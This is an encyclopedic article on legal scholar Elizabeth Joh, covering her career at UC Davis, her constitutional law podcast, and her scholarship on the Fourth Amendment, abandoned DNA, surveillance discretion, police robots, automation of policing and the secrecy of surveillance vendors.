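# Elizabeth Joh: legal scholar of policing, surveillance and technology

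## Education, career at UC Davis and the law she studies

Elizabeth E. Joh is an American legal scholar who studies how the law regulates the police and how technology changes what the police can do. She has taught at the University of California, Davis, School of Law since 2003. Lawyers know her mainly for her articles on DNA collection, software that picks out people for investigation, police robots, and the companies that sell police their tools. A wider audience knows her from a podcast in which she explains constitutional law to the radio producer Roman Mars.

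### Training and career

Joh studied literature at Yale, according to her profile at Life of the Law, a legal journalism project on whose advisory panel she served. She then earned a law degree (J.D.) and a Ph.D. in Law and Society at New York University. Law and Society scholars study how people apply law, live with it and get around it, using methods from sociology, anthropology, political science and history. To study speeding, for example, a conventional legal scholar would read the traffic code and the court decisions on it, while a Law and Society researcher might ride in a patrol car for a month and note which drivers the officer lets go.

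Her dissertation, *Within the law, without the state, and for a profit* (2004), is a 369-page study of the rise of private policing, meaning the guards and patrols that companies and property owners hire. She also wrote an early article on the subject while she was an acting professor at Davis, the title that University of California law schools give to faculty who do not yet have tenure. She wrote that private police in the United States outnumbered public police by at least three to one and did many of the same jobs, yet the law drew an almost absolute line between the two. A guard in a shopping mall can watch, question and eject people much as an officer would, but the constitutional rules on police procedure seldom apply to the guard because they bind the government. Joh thanked David Garland, a sociologist of punishment, and Jerome Skolnick, a sociologist of policing, among others, for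 their comments. The article is an early example of her approach, in which she starts from what policing consists of in practice and then asks how much of it the law covers.

Joh clerked for Judge Stephen Reinhardt in 2002–2003, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Joh Honored with 2017 Distinguished Teaching Award*. Reinhardt, a prominent liberal, sat on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Clerks there research cases and help draft opinions, usually for a year. Joh went straight from the clerkship to Davis. Her dissertation is dated 2004, so she apparently finished it after she began teaching. Her courses have included criminal law, criminal procedure, constitutional law, and law and society.

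Joh was a visiting professor at Stanford Law School in 2008–2009. A student who heard her speak there about DNA wrote up the talk in *Abandoned DNA* (2008), a post on the technology policy blog The Technology Liberation Front. She remains an affiliate scholar of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, also lists her as an affiliate scholar.

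Her research extends beyond technology. The publication list on her UC Davis School of Law profile begins with a 1998 article, written with James B. Jacobs, on the 1996 burnings of Black churches. Later entries include a 2009 article in the *Stanford Law Review* on undercover officers who commit crimes as part of the job, and a 2015 article with her Davis colleague Thomas Joo on bystanders harmed by police stings.

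Joh received the 2017 teaching award on 2 March of that year. Davis gives it to one member of the law faculty annually for "stellar performances in the classroom", according to UC Davis School of Law's *Distinguished Teaching Award*. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, chose her paper on surveillance vendors as one of six winners of its eighth annual prize for privacy research useful to policymakers. In 2019 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, elected her a member. The institute caps its elected membership at 3,000 and is best known for its Restatements, systematic summaries of areas of American law that judges often cite although they have no legal force of their own. American Law Institute's *ALI Elects 62 New Members* lists Joh in the same group as her Davis colleague Afra Afsharipour, a scholar of corporate law.

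Joh shares her current title, Martin Luther King Jr. Professor of Law, with several colleagues. The law school is named after King, and its building is King Hall. A UC Davis School of Law directory lists Joh, Afsharipour and Lisa Ikemoto with the title. Gabriel Chin, who writes on criminal procedure, has it in his author's note at the history site Bunk, and Darien Shanske, a tax law scholar, has it in his at the trade magazine Financial Planning.

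Joh has also advised official bodies on police technology, among them a National Academies committee on facial recognition.

### The podcast and the journalism

In 2017 Joh and her neighbour Mars, already well known for the design podcast *99% Invisible*, started the podcast *What Trump Can Teach Us About Con Law*. According to WBEZ's *Intro to a new Roman Mars podcast*, the premise came from Joh's classroom. Introductory constitutional law is normally a settled course, but she had begun checking Twitter five minutes before class to see what the president had said and work out how it fitted with two centuries of court decisions. Each episode starts with an event in the news and explains the constitutional rule behind it.

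After Donald Trump left office in 2021, the show continued as *What Roman Mars Can Learn About Con Law*. It later paused, then returned on 10 June 2025 with a long episode on the Alien Enemies Act, an old wartime statute that the second Trump administration was using to deport people. The hosts also announced a companion series, *The 99% Invisible Breakdown: The Constitution*. According to 99% Invisible's *The Return of Con Law*, they would read one section of the 7,600-word Constitution each month and spend the second half of each episode on a current event. In the first instalment, *Constitution Breakdown #1*, Joh promised a look at "the genius and the many, many flaws of the Constitution".

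The current-events halves of the new series still come out separately under the old title, *What Trump Can Teach Us About Con Law*. Podbean's list for that title includes episodes on troops in Los Angeles, tariffs, attacks on Venezuelan boats and gerrymandering. Episode 99, *A Certain Dangerous Engine*, appeared on 9 October 2026 and connects a booby-trapped garden in Regency England with artificial intelligence.

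Her essays for newspapers and magazines cover similar subjects, with more about the police. *Slate* has published her most often. In March 2020, in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, she explained in *Politico* that states and local governments can close private businesses and restrict people's movement. *Year One*, her November 2017 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, opens with the outlandish hypotheticals that law professors set their students, such as whether someone can sue a sitting president for inciting a riot while a candidate. She argued that such questions were no longer abstract. Reporters also ask her for comment. When *Wired* asked in November 2025 about the surveillance systems that Zohran Mamdani would inherit as mayor of New York, she said his progressive ideals conflicted with the city's policies on police surveillance, and predicted that immigration enforcement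 would be a flashpoint.

### The Fourth Amendment and what counts as a search

Most of Joh's scholarship concerns the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government. *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (Bomboy, 2026) reprints the amendment in full, including its requirement that a warrant be based on probable cause and describe the place to be searched and the things to be seized. If the police think a man keeps stolen laptops in his flat, they must ordinarily persuade a judge that they have probable cause before they go in, and a warrant for laptops does not entitle them to read his letters. If they ignore these rules, a court may exclude what they found from his trial.

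All this applies only if the police have carried out a seizure or a "search", a word lawyers use more narrowly than other people do. For a long time the Supreme Court looked for a physical trespass, until *Katz v. United States* in 1967. In that case, FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth. The device never entered the booth, and the suspect did not own the booth. The Court still ruled against the government because a person who shuts the door of a phone booth can reasonably expect that nobody is broadcasting the call, as Ashbrook Center's *Our Right to Privacy* recounts. Since then the main test has been whether the police invaded a "reasonable expectation of privacy". Physical intrusion on someone's property, such as attaching a GPS tracker to a car, can still count as a search.

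In 1988 the Court held that officers who go through household rubbish bags left at the kerb are not conducting a search, since neighbours, scavengers and animals can also get at the bags. Because it is not a search, officers need neither a warrant nor any reason to look. Sacharoff (2013), in *The Relational Nature of Privacy*, objects that the Court treats privacy as all or nothing and ignores who is looking. Most people would mind a detective reading their discarded bank statements much more than an animal tearing open the bag. Sacharoff's objection bears directly on Joh's work on DNA, because people shed genetic material on things they throw away.

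### Information in other people's hands

The third-party doctrine extends the same reasoning to records. People who voluntarily give information to someone else, the Court said in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), have no legitimate expectation of privacy in it. The information in *Smith* was the telephone numbers a man had dialled, which he had necessarily passed to the phone company. A bank statement is the more familiar case: a customer may regard last Tuesday's payment to a clinic as nobody's business, but as far as this doctrine goes the police can get the record from the bank without a warrant. (Statutes sometimes add protection that the Constitution does not.)

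Few people in 1979 could have avoided having a telephone or a bank account, so it was already doubtful that they shared their records "voluntarily." Mobile phones made it more doubtful, because a phone connects to nearby towers all day even when its owner makes no calls, and the carrier logs those connections. Someone with a few weeks of the log can work out where the owner sleeps, worships and sees a doctor.

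In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators of a string of robberies had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's location records from phone companies without a warrant. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was a search, for which police generally need a warrant, even though the records belonged to a third party. It ruled that obtaining seven days of records was enough to count as a search and did not decide about shorter periods. The majority relied on how revealing the data are and how hard it is to live without a phone, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts described the decision as narrow and did not overrule *Smith*, so *Carpenter* limited the third-party doctrine without ending it.

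The Court later moved the limit in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. The case arose from the robbery of a Virginia credit union in which the thief took $195,000. The police used a geofence warrant, which directs a company, in this case Google, to identify the phones that were inside a given area at a given time. The Trump administration argued that Chatrie had voluntarily let Google collect the information, but the Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Carpenter* had concerned days or months of records; NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that *Chatrie* concerned only a few hours. Chatrie may still lose, because a search with a valid warrant is lawful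 and the justices left the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable, as Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains.

Joh published her first articles on DNA and on data between 2006 and 2016, when the third-party doctrine still applied almost in full. Some of the gaps she described have since narrowed.

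### Stops, suspicion and discretion

The Fourth Amendment also covers seizures of people, and the mildest common form is the investigative stop. Lawyers call it a Terry stop, after *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in which a Cleveland detective had watched men pace past a shop window as if planning to rob the store. The stop requires only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than the probable cause needed for an arrest. An officer who sees someone walk down a row of parked cars at two in the morning, trying each door handle, may hold that person briefly and ask questions.

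Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts that point to a crime, not just a hunch. If a shopkeeper reports a robbery by a tall man in a red jacket with a torn sleeve, and minutes later an officer sees a man matching that description two streets away, the officer has enough for a stop. Seeing a man who merely seems nervous in a neighbourhood with a lot of robberies is not enough. The standard assumes that an officer observed something and can later describe it to a judge, so it is hard to apply when the suspicion comes from a computer.

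Police discretion is the freedom to choose whom to stop, cite or arrest among the many people the law would allow. On a motorway where nearly everyone is speeding, an officer can pull over any driver but doesn't have to stop anyone. Courts do little to supervise this choice. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), a traffic stop satisfies the Fourth Amendment if the driver broke a traffic rule, whatever the officer's motive, although a driver singled out by race can still bring a claim under another part of the Constitution. Most people encounter the state through stops like these. Gabriel Chin, Joh's colleague at Davis, called the police "the real face" of government in a podcast from Ohio State University (2023).

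In the winter of 2014–2015, New York patrol officers staged an unofficial slowdown and wrote far fewer tickets. This was something like a natural experiment in police discretion, since the law had not changed. As officers went back to work, Joh asked in an essay for Life of the Law what a "normal" amount of law enforcement would be. The Fourth Amendment does not set that amount or specify whom the police should watch. An officer who follows someone down a public street, watching with the naked eye, has ordinarily made neither a search nor a stop and needs no reason to begin.

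## DNA, data and police discretion under the Fourth Amendment

Police officers need no reason to follow someone down the street or to pick up what that person throws away. The saliva on a discarded coffee cup contains the person's DNA. In *Reclaiming "Abandoned" DNA* (2006), Joh describes how Los Angeles detectives used a cup to tie Adolph Laudenberg to a series of decades-old murders. They had long suspected him but had found no other evidence. Joh is concerned that detectives could collect anyone's DNA this way, with or without a reason.

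### From rubbish to genes

A detective who suspects a woman of burglary only on a hunch cannot get a warrant to swab her cheek, but he can get her DNA without one by waiting in a café until she throws away her cup. Watching her is not a search, and neither is taking the cup, which the law treats like the kerbside rubbish in *California v. Greenwood* (1988). The few courts that had ruled on the point by 2006 held that the DNA on a discarded object is abandoned along with it. Nebraska's supreme court, for instance, rejected a suspect's claim that police needed a warrant to test cigarettes he had left at the police station.

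Joh accepts that anyone may look at a discarded cup, but she disputes that this makes the DNA on it open to analysis. Abandoning something means choosing to give it up, and nobody chooses to shed cells. A person worried about snoopers can shred a bank statement but can't go outdoors without leaving DNA. The size of a DNA sample also doesn't limit how much the police can learn from it, and Joh compares a sample to a microchip that holds a whole library. According to The Technology Liberation Front, she said in her 2008 talk at Stanford that people who toss a soda bottle into a public bin know that others may see it but do not expect anyone to mine it for genetic information.

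She also looked for better comparisons than rubbish but rejected each one. Fingerprints are the closest, since people also leave them everywhere, but they reveal little beyond identity. The law on corpses and donated organs is too unsettled to help. A Maryland court once held that a hospital patient had abandoned his excrement, from which police recovered balloons of hashish oil, but those officers wanted the drugs, not the patient's genome. Joh concluded that DNA needs its own rules, a position she calls genetic exceptionalism. The idea remains in dispute. Holland (2019) wrote in *Novel Features of Considerable Biologic Interest* that DNA "almost seems to beg for its own set of rules", and found the question most debated where police collect abandoned DNA.

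Under the existing rule, when the state draws a convicted prisoner's blood for its DNA database, a court will at least weigh the intrusion against the state's interest, though prisoners have nearly always lost. Oddly, the woman in the café doesn't get even that review. Police may keep her sample and test it again in an unrelated case. They might also add her profile to a database, since neither federal nor state law was clear on whether they could. Joh called the method "a backdoor to population-wide data banking". She said the public should debate a national DNA database before the police built one from samples collected this way, but she did not say that such a database would be wrong.

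Joh expected little help from the courts, so she turned to legislatures. Her main proposal was that police should get a warrant before they collect shed DNA from a particular person who has not consented. The rule would not cover DNA that an unknown offender leaves at a crime scene, because the police have nobody to target yet. She wrote that this would burden the police no more than the existing rule for taking blood or saliva directly. That is true, but it omits the main drawback. Detectives often collect DNA from a discarded cup because they have only a hunch, so a warrant rule would have blocked some of the cases she describes, quite possibly Laudenberg's. It would also stop police from quietly clearing an innocent suspect. A rule that required only reasonable suspicion would block fewer of these cases and still prevent random collection.

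Edward Imwinkelried and David Kaye, two scholars of scientific evidence, argued in 2001 that courts should treat cells people leave in public the same way as fingerprints. They reasoned that police want to match a suspect to a crime scene and have little incentive to look for anything else. They added that the databases hold only numbers describing a few spots on the genome, chosen because they reveal no known illness. Joh replied that laboratories keep the physical samples too, and that scientists were still finding functions in DNA they had once dismissed as junk. Later events have partly supported each side. American police have not adopted screening for a "crime gene", a possibility that Joh's essay discusses for several pages. But they have gone beyond matching by paying companies to predict suspects' eye colour and ancestry from crime scene DNA.

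### DNA theft by private people

Because the Fourth Amendment binds only the government, it would not stop a journalist from taking a candidate's water glass after a debate and testing the DNA on it for a gene linked to dementia. Ordinary theft law would offer little protection either, because the glass is worth almost nothing. In *DNA Theft* (2011), Joh proposed making it a crime to collect and test another person's DNA without consent. *Reason* magazine discussed several of her scenarios, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Joh Cited on Privacy and Genetic Information in Reason*.

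Joh had sketched the idea in a footnote five years earlier. Kaye and a co-author, Michael Smith, had asked whether a man who bleeds on a crosswalk after a car hits him could forbid everyone else to take a few drops, a question they meant to sound absurd. Joh responded that people can keep some things private even in public, pointing out that Congress had recently made it a crime to photograph people's private areas without consent, in some circumstances even in public places.

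In 2021, Florida made it a crime to take someone's DNA without consent, much like the crime Joh had proposed, but exempted criminal investigations. A journalist who secretly collected someone's DNA in a café could therefore be prosecuted there, while a detective who did so for an investigation could not.

### Arrestees and their relatives

In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, the swabbing of a suspect's cheek for DNA as a booking procedure comparable to fingerprinting. Maryland officers had arrested Alonzo King for assault in 2009 and swabbed his cheek at booking. His profile matched evidence from an unsolved 2003 rape, and a court convicted him of that rape. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that the police already knew who King was and that the real purpose was to solve old crimes.

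The majority was reassured that the numbers in the database do not reveal genetic traits. In *Policing by Numbers* (2014), Joh criticised courts for not looking beyond these numbers, since most states also keep the samples indefinitely and each sample contains the whole genome. She acknowledged two barriers to abuse at the time, legal limits on disclosure and the cost of sequencing. The cost of sequencing one genome had already fallen from nearly $100 million in 2001 to less than $6,000 in 2013. It has since dropped below $1,000, so the law is now the main protection.

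Many arrests never lead to a conviction, and states that take arrestees' DNA generally let people who are not convicted have it erased. Joh titled a 2015 article about this right "The Myth of Arrestee DNA Expungement". Many states require former arrestees to apply, so the DNA of people who don't know about the right or can't manage the paperwork stays in the database. Maryland's law instead required the state to destroy the samples of people who were not convicted.

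A database also exposes people who are not in it. Joh described familial searches, in which police look for a partial match because it may lead them to a close relative of the person on file. Four years later, investigators in California used a similar method to search a much larger set of relatives. They were looking for the Golden State Killer, who had raped and murdered across the state in the 1970s and 1980s. They uploaded DNA from his crimes to GEDmatch, a site where hobbyists post consumer test results to find family. The search found distant cousins, and the investigators built family trees from these until they reached Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer. They took DNA from his car door handle and from a tissue in his rubbish, and it matched the killer's. DeAngelo pleaded guilty in 2020 to thirteen murders.

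The case strongly supports police use of DNA, but its final step was the one Joh wanted to restrict. Her rule might not have prevented the arrest, however. By the time the police wanted the tissue, they had a family tree and a suspect of the right age who had lived in the right places, which may well have persuaded a judge to issue a warrant. Joh's 2019 *New York Times* essay on genetic privacy was titled "Want to See My Genes? Get a Warrant".

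State courts have mostly sided with the police. In 2007 the Washington Supreme Court upheld the murder conviction of John Athan. Seattle detectives had posed as a law firm and invited him to join a lawsuit over traffic fines so that he would lick the return envelope. In 2014 Maryland's highest court ruled 4–3 that police could test the sweat a man had left on the armrests of a chair, even though he had refused to give a sample. In 2023 the Iowa Supreme Court allowed a warrantless test of a drinking straw from a restaurant, in a case that had begun with a genealogy search. Legislatures have done a little more to restrict the police, as Joh predicted. Since 2021 Maryland has required a judge's approval for genealogy searches and limited them to serious crimes, and Montana has required a warrant to search consumer DNA databases.

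### Taking the officer out of the traffic stop

While criticising a new police power, Joh was also looking for technology that might take away the power to make pretextual stops. Joh (2007) examined these stops in *Discretionless Policing*. In a pretextual stop, an officer pulls a driver over for a minor traffic offence to look for something else.

The leading case is *Whren v. United States*. Plainclothes vice officers in a part of Washington, D.C., known for drugs stopped two Black men in a car and found drugs. The officers said the men had turned without signalling and driven off too fast. The department's own rules barred plainclothes officers from making ordinary traffic stops. The defendants wanted the Supreme Court to ask whether a reasonable officer *would* have stopped them for the traffic offence, but the justices asked only whether an officer *could* have. According to *Arbitrary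 Law Enforcement Is Unreasonable* (2016), critics have attacked the decision ever since, and the Court has kept reaffirming it.

Joh found her alternative in a federal plan for cars that would constantly exchange data by radio with one another and with devices in the road. The plan was mainly meant to prevent crashes, but Joh saw that a city could also use the data to ticket every speeding driver, and then tell its officers to stop making most traffic stops. She judged that six of the seven reasons police most often gave for stops were suitable for automation. Under this system, the two men in *Whren* would only have received tickets, and the police would have needed some evidence about drugs to stop them on that suspicion.

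The sociologist Jerome Skolnick had found that officers used discretion even in parking enforcement, because drivers could plead with them. Joh argued that automated enforcement would avoid this because nobody can plead with a roadside sensor, though she conceded that police on patrol would find other grounds for stops. The criminologist Ronald Clarke suspected that people want a fair chance of getting away with small offences, which Joh considered a weak justification. She took more seriously the worry that automatic tickets might alienate people from the law just as unfair officers do.

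She also concluded that the Fourth Amendment would probably not be an obstacle, since drivers could expect little privacy in their movements on public roads. The radio system was never widely adopted, and in 2020 federal regulators gave most of its frequencies to Wi-Fi. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy similarly forecast that self-driving cars might end pretextual stops but could also allow police to routinely reconstruct people's past trips.

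Joh found that police discretion is even less supervised in undercover work. *Breaking the Law to Enforce It* (2009) describes officers who launder money for drug cartels, buy stolen goods or print counterfeit bills to gather evidence or protect a false identity. The law does not treat these acts as crimes if the officers' superiors have approved them. Joh called the practice "authorized criminality" and objected that it is secret and largely unaccountable. The case for it is that an undercover officer who refuses to break any law will soon be found out, so the practical question is who should set the limits.

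### Choosing whom to watch

By the middle of the next decade Joh was writing mainly about data. In *Policing by Numbers* she introduced the term "surveillance discretion", the freedom of the police to decide who should be the focus of investigation, and she built *The New Surveillance Discretion* (2016) around it. The police exercise this freedom before any stop, search or arrest. They need some of it because they cannot develop reasonable suspicion about anyone without first taking a look, and courts do not ask them to justify that look. Joh argues that this did little harm while a department had the resources to follow only a few people. An algorithmic surveillance tool removes that limit because it can monitor everyone at once and alert an officer to those who seem suspicious.

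Her clearest example is the licence plate reader, a camera that can record up to fifty plates a second, with the time and place of each. In response to a records request, the police in Oakland, California, released three years of data containing 4.6 million scans of 1.1 million plates. One car appeared 459 times in two years. Police can use such records to check an alibi or trace a stolen car. They can also draw a virtual fence around a place known for drug dealing and identify every car that keeps coming back. Some of those drivers will be buying drugs, but others will be visiting family, and before the cameras officers would have had no reason to notice them.

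Bambauer (2015), in *The Lost Nuance of Big Data Policing*, objects that scholars overlook the benefits of filtering. Software can show officers the few relevant records and hide the rest, which protects bystanders and leaves less to an officer's discretion. As Joh reports, Bambauer would require a warrant when police start from a suspect and search through data about that person, but not when they start from a crime and look for whoever was there. This rule would stop a detective from looking up a personal enemy. It is harder to apply to the virtual fence, where the police have neither a suspect nor a particular crime.

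Joh acknowledges that software could reduce bias based on race or class, as she hoped in 2007, and her earlier and later views mostly do not conflict. The system she imagined in 2007 would apply a fixed rule, such as a speed limit, to every driver without singling anyone out. The tools she criticised in 2016 single people out by standards of suspicion that the police or their suppliers choose. But the earlier system would have needed a nationwide network of roadside sensors to track cars, which would have produced the kind of data she later worried about. In 2007 she thought statutes could deal with the privacy problem and that it did not justify a ban, but by 2016 she had become more worried.

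### Licence plate cameras after *Chatrie*

In 2013 Joh asked whether predictive policing, the use of statistics to forecast crime, was constitutional, and answered that "we don't know yet", according to UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Joh Publishes Essay on 'Big Data' and Policing*. On licence plate cameras, judges began to give answers in 2026, and they disagreed. An officer in Oklahoma had entered a Californian plate in a national database and pulled up about 50 records of where the car had been. A federal district court held that this was a search and required a warrant. Another court had just ruled the opposite way, as Orin Kerr, a Fourth Amendment scholar, recounts in Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*. (Flock is the best-known maker of the cameras.)

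Both courts could draw on *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision on phone location data. A 1983 case about a radio beeper had held that nobody can expect privacy in a car's movements on public roads. *Carpenter* weakened that rule in 2018 by protecting the accumulated record of a person's movements, but a court could still ask how much the police had learned. Kerr reads *Chatrie* as shifting the focus to what the technology can do, according to Stanford Law School's *In Lillick Chair Lecture, Orin Kerr Examines the Fourth Amendment Challenges*. On that reading, even a brief query might be a search if the network behind it could track a car for months. CyberScoop's *Supreme Court delivers 'major win' for tech privacy in Chatrie ruling* (2026) reports that the *Chatrie* dissenters warned of "seismic" implications for the Fourth Amendment.

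Kerr thinks judges have two coherent options: either a query of the camera network is always a search, or it is never a search on public roads. Most people would prefer something in between, but he finds the compromises awkward. If the answer depended on how many cameras a town has, the police would install just fewer than the limit. If it depended on whether officers had combined data from different cameras, courts would struggle to say when ordinary detective work becomes a search. He expects judges to disagree sharply.

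If courts treat a query as a search, an officer will generally need probable cause before looking up a car's past movements, and a judge will review the choice of target at a stage where Joh found no review. If they don't, the choice of which drivers to target will remain as unreviewed as it was in 2016. Under either rule, police could still use software to analyze public social media posts or their own arrest records, because neither involves tracking anyone's movements.

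*Chatrie* could also help the woman in the café. If people don't forfeit privacy through ordinary phone use, they arguably shouldn't forfeit it by shedding DNA on a coffee cup, which is even less voluntary. But the decision concerned phone location, and the state rulings on the chair and the straw came before it, so a court would still have to extend its reasoning to DNA.

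## Robots, automation and the companies that supply the police

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and wounded several others. He then took cover in a building and told negotiators he would kill more. The police attached a pound of C4 explosive to a remote-controlled robot built for bomb disposal, drove it to where he was hiding and set off the charge, killing him. American police had never before deliberately killed someone with a robot.

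### Force at a distance

Joh opens *Policing Police Robots* (2016) with the Dallas killing, but most of the article is about machines that did not yet exist. She expected police robots to become cheap and common, and some to make their own decisions about using force.

Her legal argument starts from the rule that an officer may use deadly force against someone who threatens serious physical harm to the officer or others. Judges reviewing such force ask what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, and they allow for split-second decisions in danger, so an officer who mistakes a phone for a gun and shoots may have acted lawfully. Joh doubts that this allowance makes sense for a robot, which feels no fear, or for an operator steering one from a safe place. After Dallas, she told HuffPost that the legal framework "assumes human decision-making about immediate human threats", according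 to Stanford CIS's *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*.

In *Police Robots Need to Be Regulated to Avoid Potential Risks*, an essay for the *New York Times*, Joh suggested that distance might make force easier to use. She also pointed out that a gun may misfire but can't be hacked, while a robot might be, since people had already hacked cars and toy drones.

Ryan Calo, a scholar of robotics law at the University of Washington, thought the Dallas police had probably acted lawfully. He said in Stanford CIS's *The Legal and Ethical Ramifications of Letting Police Kill Suspects With Robots* that if they could have justified throwing a grenade at Johnson, they could probably justify using a robot to deliver a bomb. Scherer (2016), in *On Robot-delivered Bombs*, took the same view of the law, reasoning that a person controlled the robot throughout and that setting off the bomb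 was legally no different from a sniper pulling a trigger. A Dallas County grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

Scherer also saw a possible benefit. Officers who think they are in danger can panic and shoot someone who poses no threat. He suggested that this may have happened to Philando Castile, whom a Minnesota officer had killed in a traffic stop the day before the Dallas attack. An operator in a control room does not need to shoot in self-defence. Joh makes a similar point in her article, adding that suspects might also be safer if robots made arrests. But Scherer shared her worry about distance. Commanders presumably hesitate less before sending a drone than a pilot, and police chiefs might come to feel the same about robots.

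A single killing cannot show whether robots would prevent more mistaken shootings than they would encourage needless ones. The Dallas killing is also easy for the police to justify, since Johnson had just killed five people and was threatening to kill again. Joh's legal point matters more when only the officer is in danger. An officer who can step back and send in a robot is mostly out of danger, and so has much less justification for killing.

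Joh wanted a ban on robots that use force autonomously, at least until there were rules on control, security and accountability. She wanted those rules to be national. The federal government cannot dictate policy to local police, but it could refuse to fund robots for departments without guidelines on deadly force. She doubted that a broader ban on lethal robots would last, because even stun guns sometimes kill and she expected the police to demand armed robots once criminals had them.

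### San Francisco's vote

In 2022, after California began requiring police to get local approval for military-style equipment, the San Francisco Police Department proposed a policy that would let it kill with a robot when lives were in imminent danger and no other option would do. The department said it had no plans to put guns on robots but might send one in carrying explosives, as Dallas police had. The city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three on 29 November. Joh discussed it with the *New York Times*, the *Sacramento Bee* and a New Zealand radio station, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Professor Joh Talks to N.Y. Times, Bee About SFPD's Potentially Lethal Use*.

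Protests followed, and a week later the supervisors reversed themselves, temporarily barring lethal use and sending the question back to a committee. Common Dreams (2022) reported that month that Dallas was still the only American case of deadly force by robot. San Francisco had at least debated the rules before using the weapon, as Joh recommends. But she had hoped to avoid such city-by-city decisions, because the next city could vote the other way.

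### Stops without officers

In 2007 Joh hoped that automatic tickets would replace most traffic stops. In *Automated Seizures* (2019), she considers a different possibility, that police might stop a self-driving car by remote command. The police would still need a legal reason for the stop. But an officer with a siren can stop only one or two cars at a time, while a command over a network could halt every car on a bridge.

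Such stops have not become routine, and the early encounters have been more awkward than sinister. In April 2022 an officer in San Francisco tried to stop an empty car run by Cruise because its headlights were off, and it drove away from him before stopping again further on. TechCrunch quoted Joh's article in its story on the incident, according to UC Davis School of Law's *TechCrunch Quotes Professor Joh on Police Stops of Autonomous Vehicles*.

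Other scholars expect self-driving cars to mean fewer stops. Woods, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Police De-Escalation*, argues that states could stop requiring driving licences for people riding in them and that police might no longer need to look for drunk drivers. The Volokh Conspiracy notes an advantage over the automated roads Joh imagined in 2007, which police could have switched off whenever they wanted to stop and question someone in person. A self-driving car that obeys the speed limit gives them no excuse for a stop. Joh worried that wealthier people would get the new cars first. In Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Mean Cops Won't Have Excuses to Pull People Over*, she said that poorer drivers would still face ordinary stops and might resent the police even more. So far self-driving cars have spread mainly as taxis, which makes the division between rich and poor less clear than she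 expected.

### What officers might forget how to do

Joh (2019), in *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, takes an old worry about factory work, that people lose a skill when a machine takes over the task, and applies it to patrol officers. She points out that policing is more routine than it may seem. Officers spend little of their time fighting crime. They direct traffic, wait for tow trucks and fill in forms, and the paperwork for one arrest can take several hours of a shift. She describes a patent for a self-driving police car that would collect a suspect, test him for alcohol, read him his rights and arrange a lawyer.

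She predicts that the first problems will arise in court, where judges defer to officers' trained sense of what looks suspicious. That deference is harder to defend if software flagged the behaviour. Departments might also reorganise around the machines. Officers would deal with the public less, which would spare people some bad encounters but also remove the ordinary contact through which police and residents get to know each other.

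The article offers good evidence that machines could do much of this work, but it does not show that any officer has lost a skill. One study Joh cites ranked 702 occupations by how easily machines could replace people, and it put security guards at high risk but not patrol officers. Joh thinks people misjudge the risk because they misunderstand what patrol involves.

Joh noted in 2019 that Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, wanted to generate police reports from its recordings. Software now does this. Ferguson, a law professor who studies police technology, describes how a language model turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report, which may become the basis of a prosecution. If an officer reads the software's fluent account before having to justify a stop in court, it may be difficult to tell what the officer actually remembers.

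In *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, Joh (2022) discusses changes that she thinks automation has already begun to make in policing. Researchers who study automation at work use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a person's task and leave everything else as it was. Early autopilots, which were meant to relieve pilots, also gave them new tasks and procedures, some of which the pilots misunderstood or ignored. Joh complains that critics of police software look mostly at its flaws, such as facial recognition that misidentifies Black women. Fixing those flaws would not show how officers behave once they have the software. Her police evidence comes from one city, Chicago, where the inspector general reported that a gunshot detection system had changed how officers acted.

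### Secrecy agreements and camera contracts

Police departments rarely build their own technology. In *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing*, Joh (2017) argues that the companies that supply it keep control over it long after the sale. She calls this influence "undue" when a company's commercial interest overrides the openness and accountability that normally apply to the police.

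Her first example is the stingray, a suitcase-sized device that imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identity and location. In 2010 its main manufacturer, the Harris Corporation, asked federal regulators to keep information about it confidential. Police departments that wanted one had to sign secrecy agreements. In 2014 Baltimore officers used a similar Harris device to find Kerron Andrews, a suspect in an attempted murder, inside a home. They had a court order that did not require probable cause, and they had not mentioned the device when they applied for it. A Maryland appeals court ruled in 2016 that the officers had needed a warrant, and excluded the evidence found in the home. The court wrote that the secrecy "obstructs the court's ability to make the necessary constitutional appraisal".

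Most defendants never got that far because they did not know about the device. A Baltimore detective testified that his department had used stingrays 4,300 times since 2007. In another Baltimore case, a detective refused to explain how the police had tracked a phone. The judge told him, "You don't have a nondisclosure agreement with the court", and prosecutors withdrew the evidence.

In an early draft of the article, Joh called Harris the party "most responsible" for the delay in bringing these questions before judges. That understates the government's responsibility. Baltimore's agreement was with the FBI, and it allowed the FBI to ask prosecutors to drop a case rather than reveal the device. Tucson's agreement fits her argument better, since the city promised Harris that it would disclose nothing without the company's consent.

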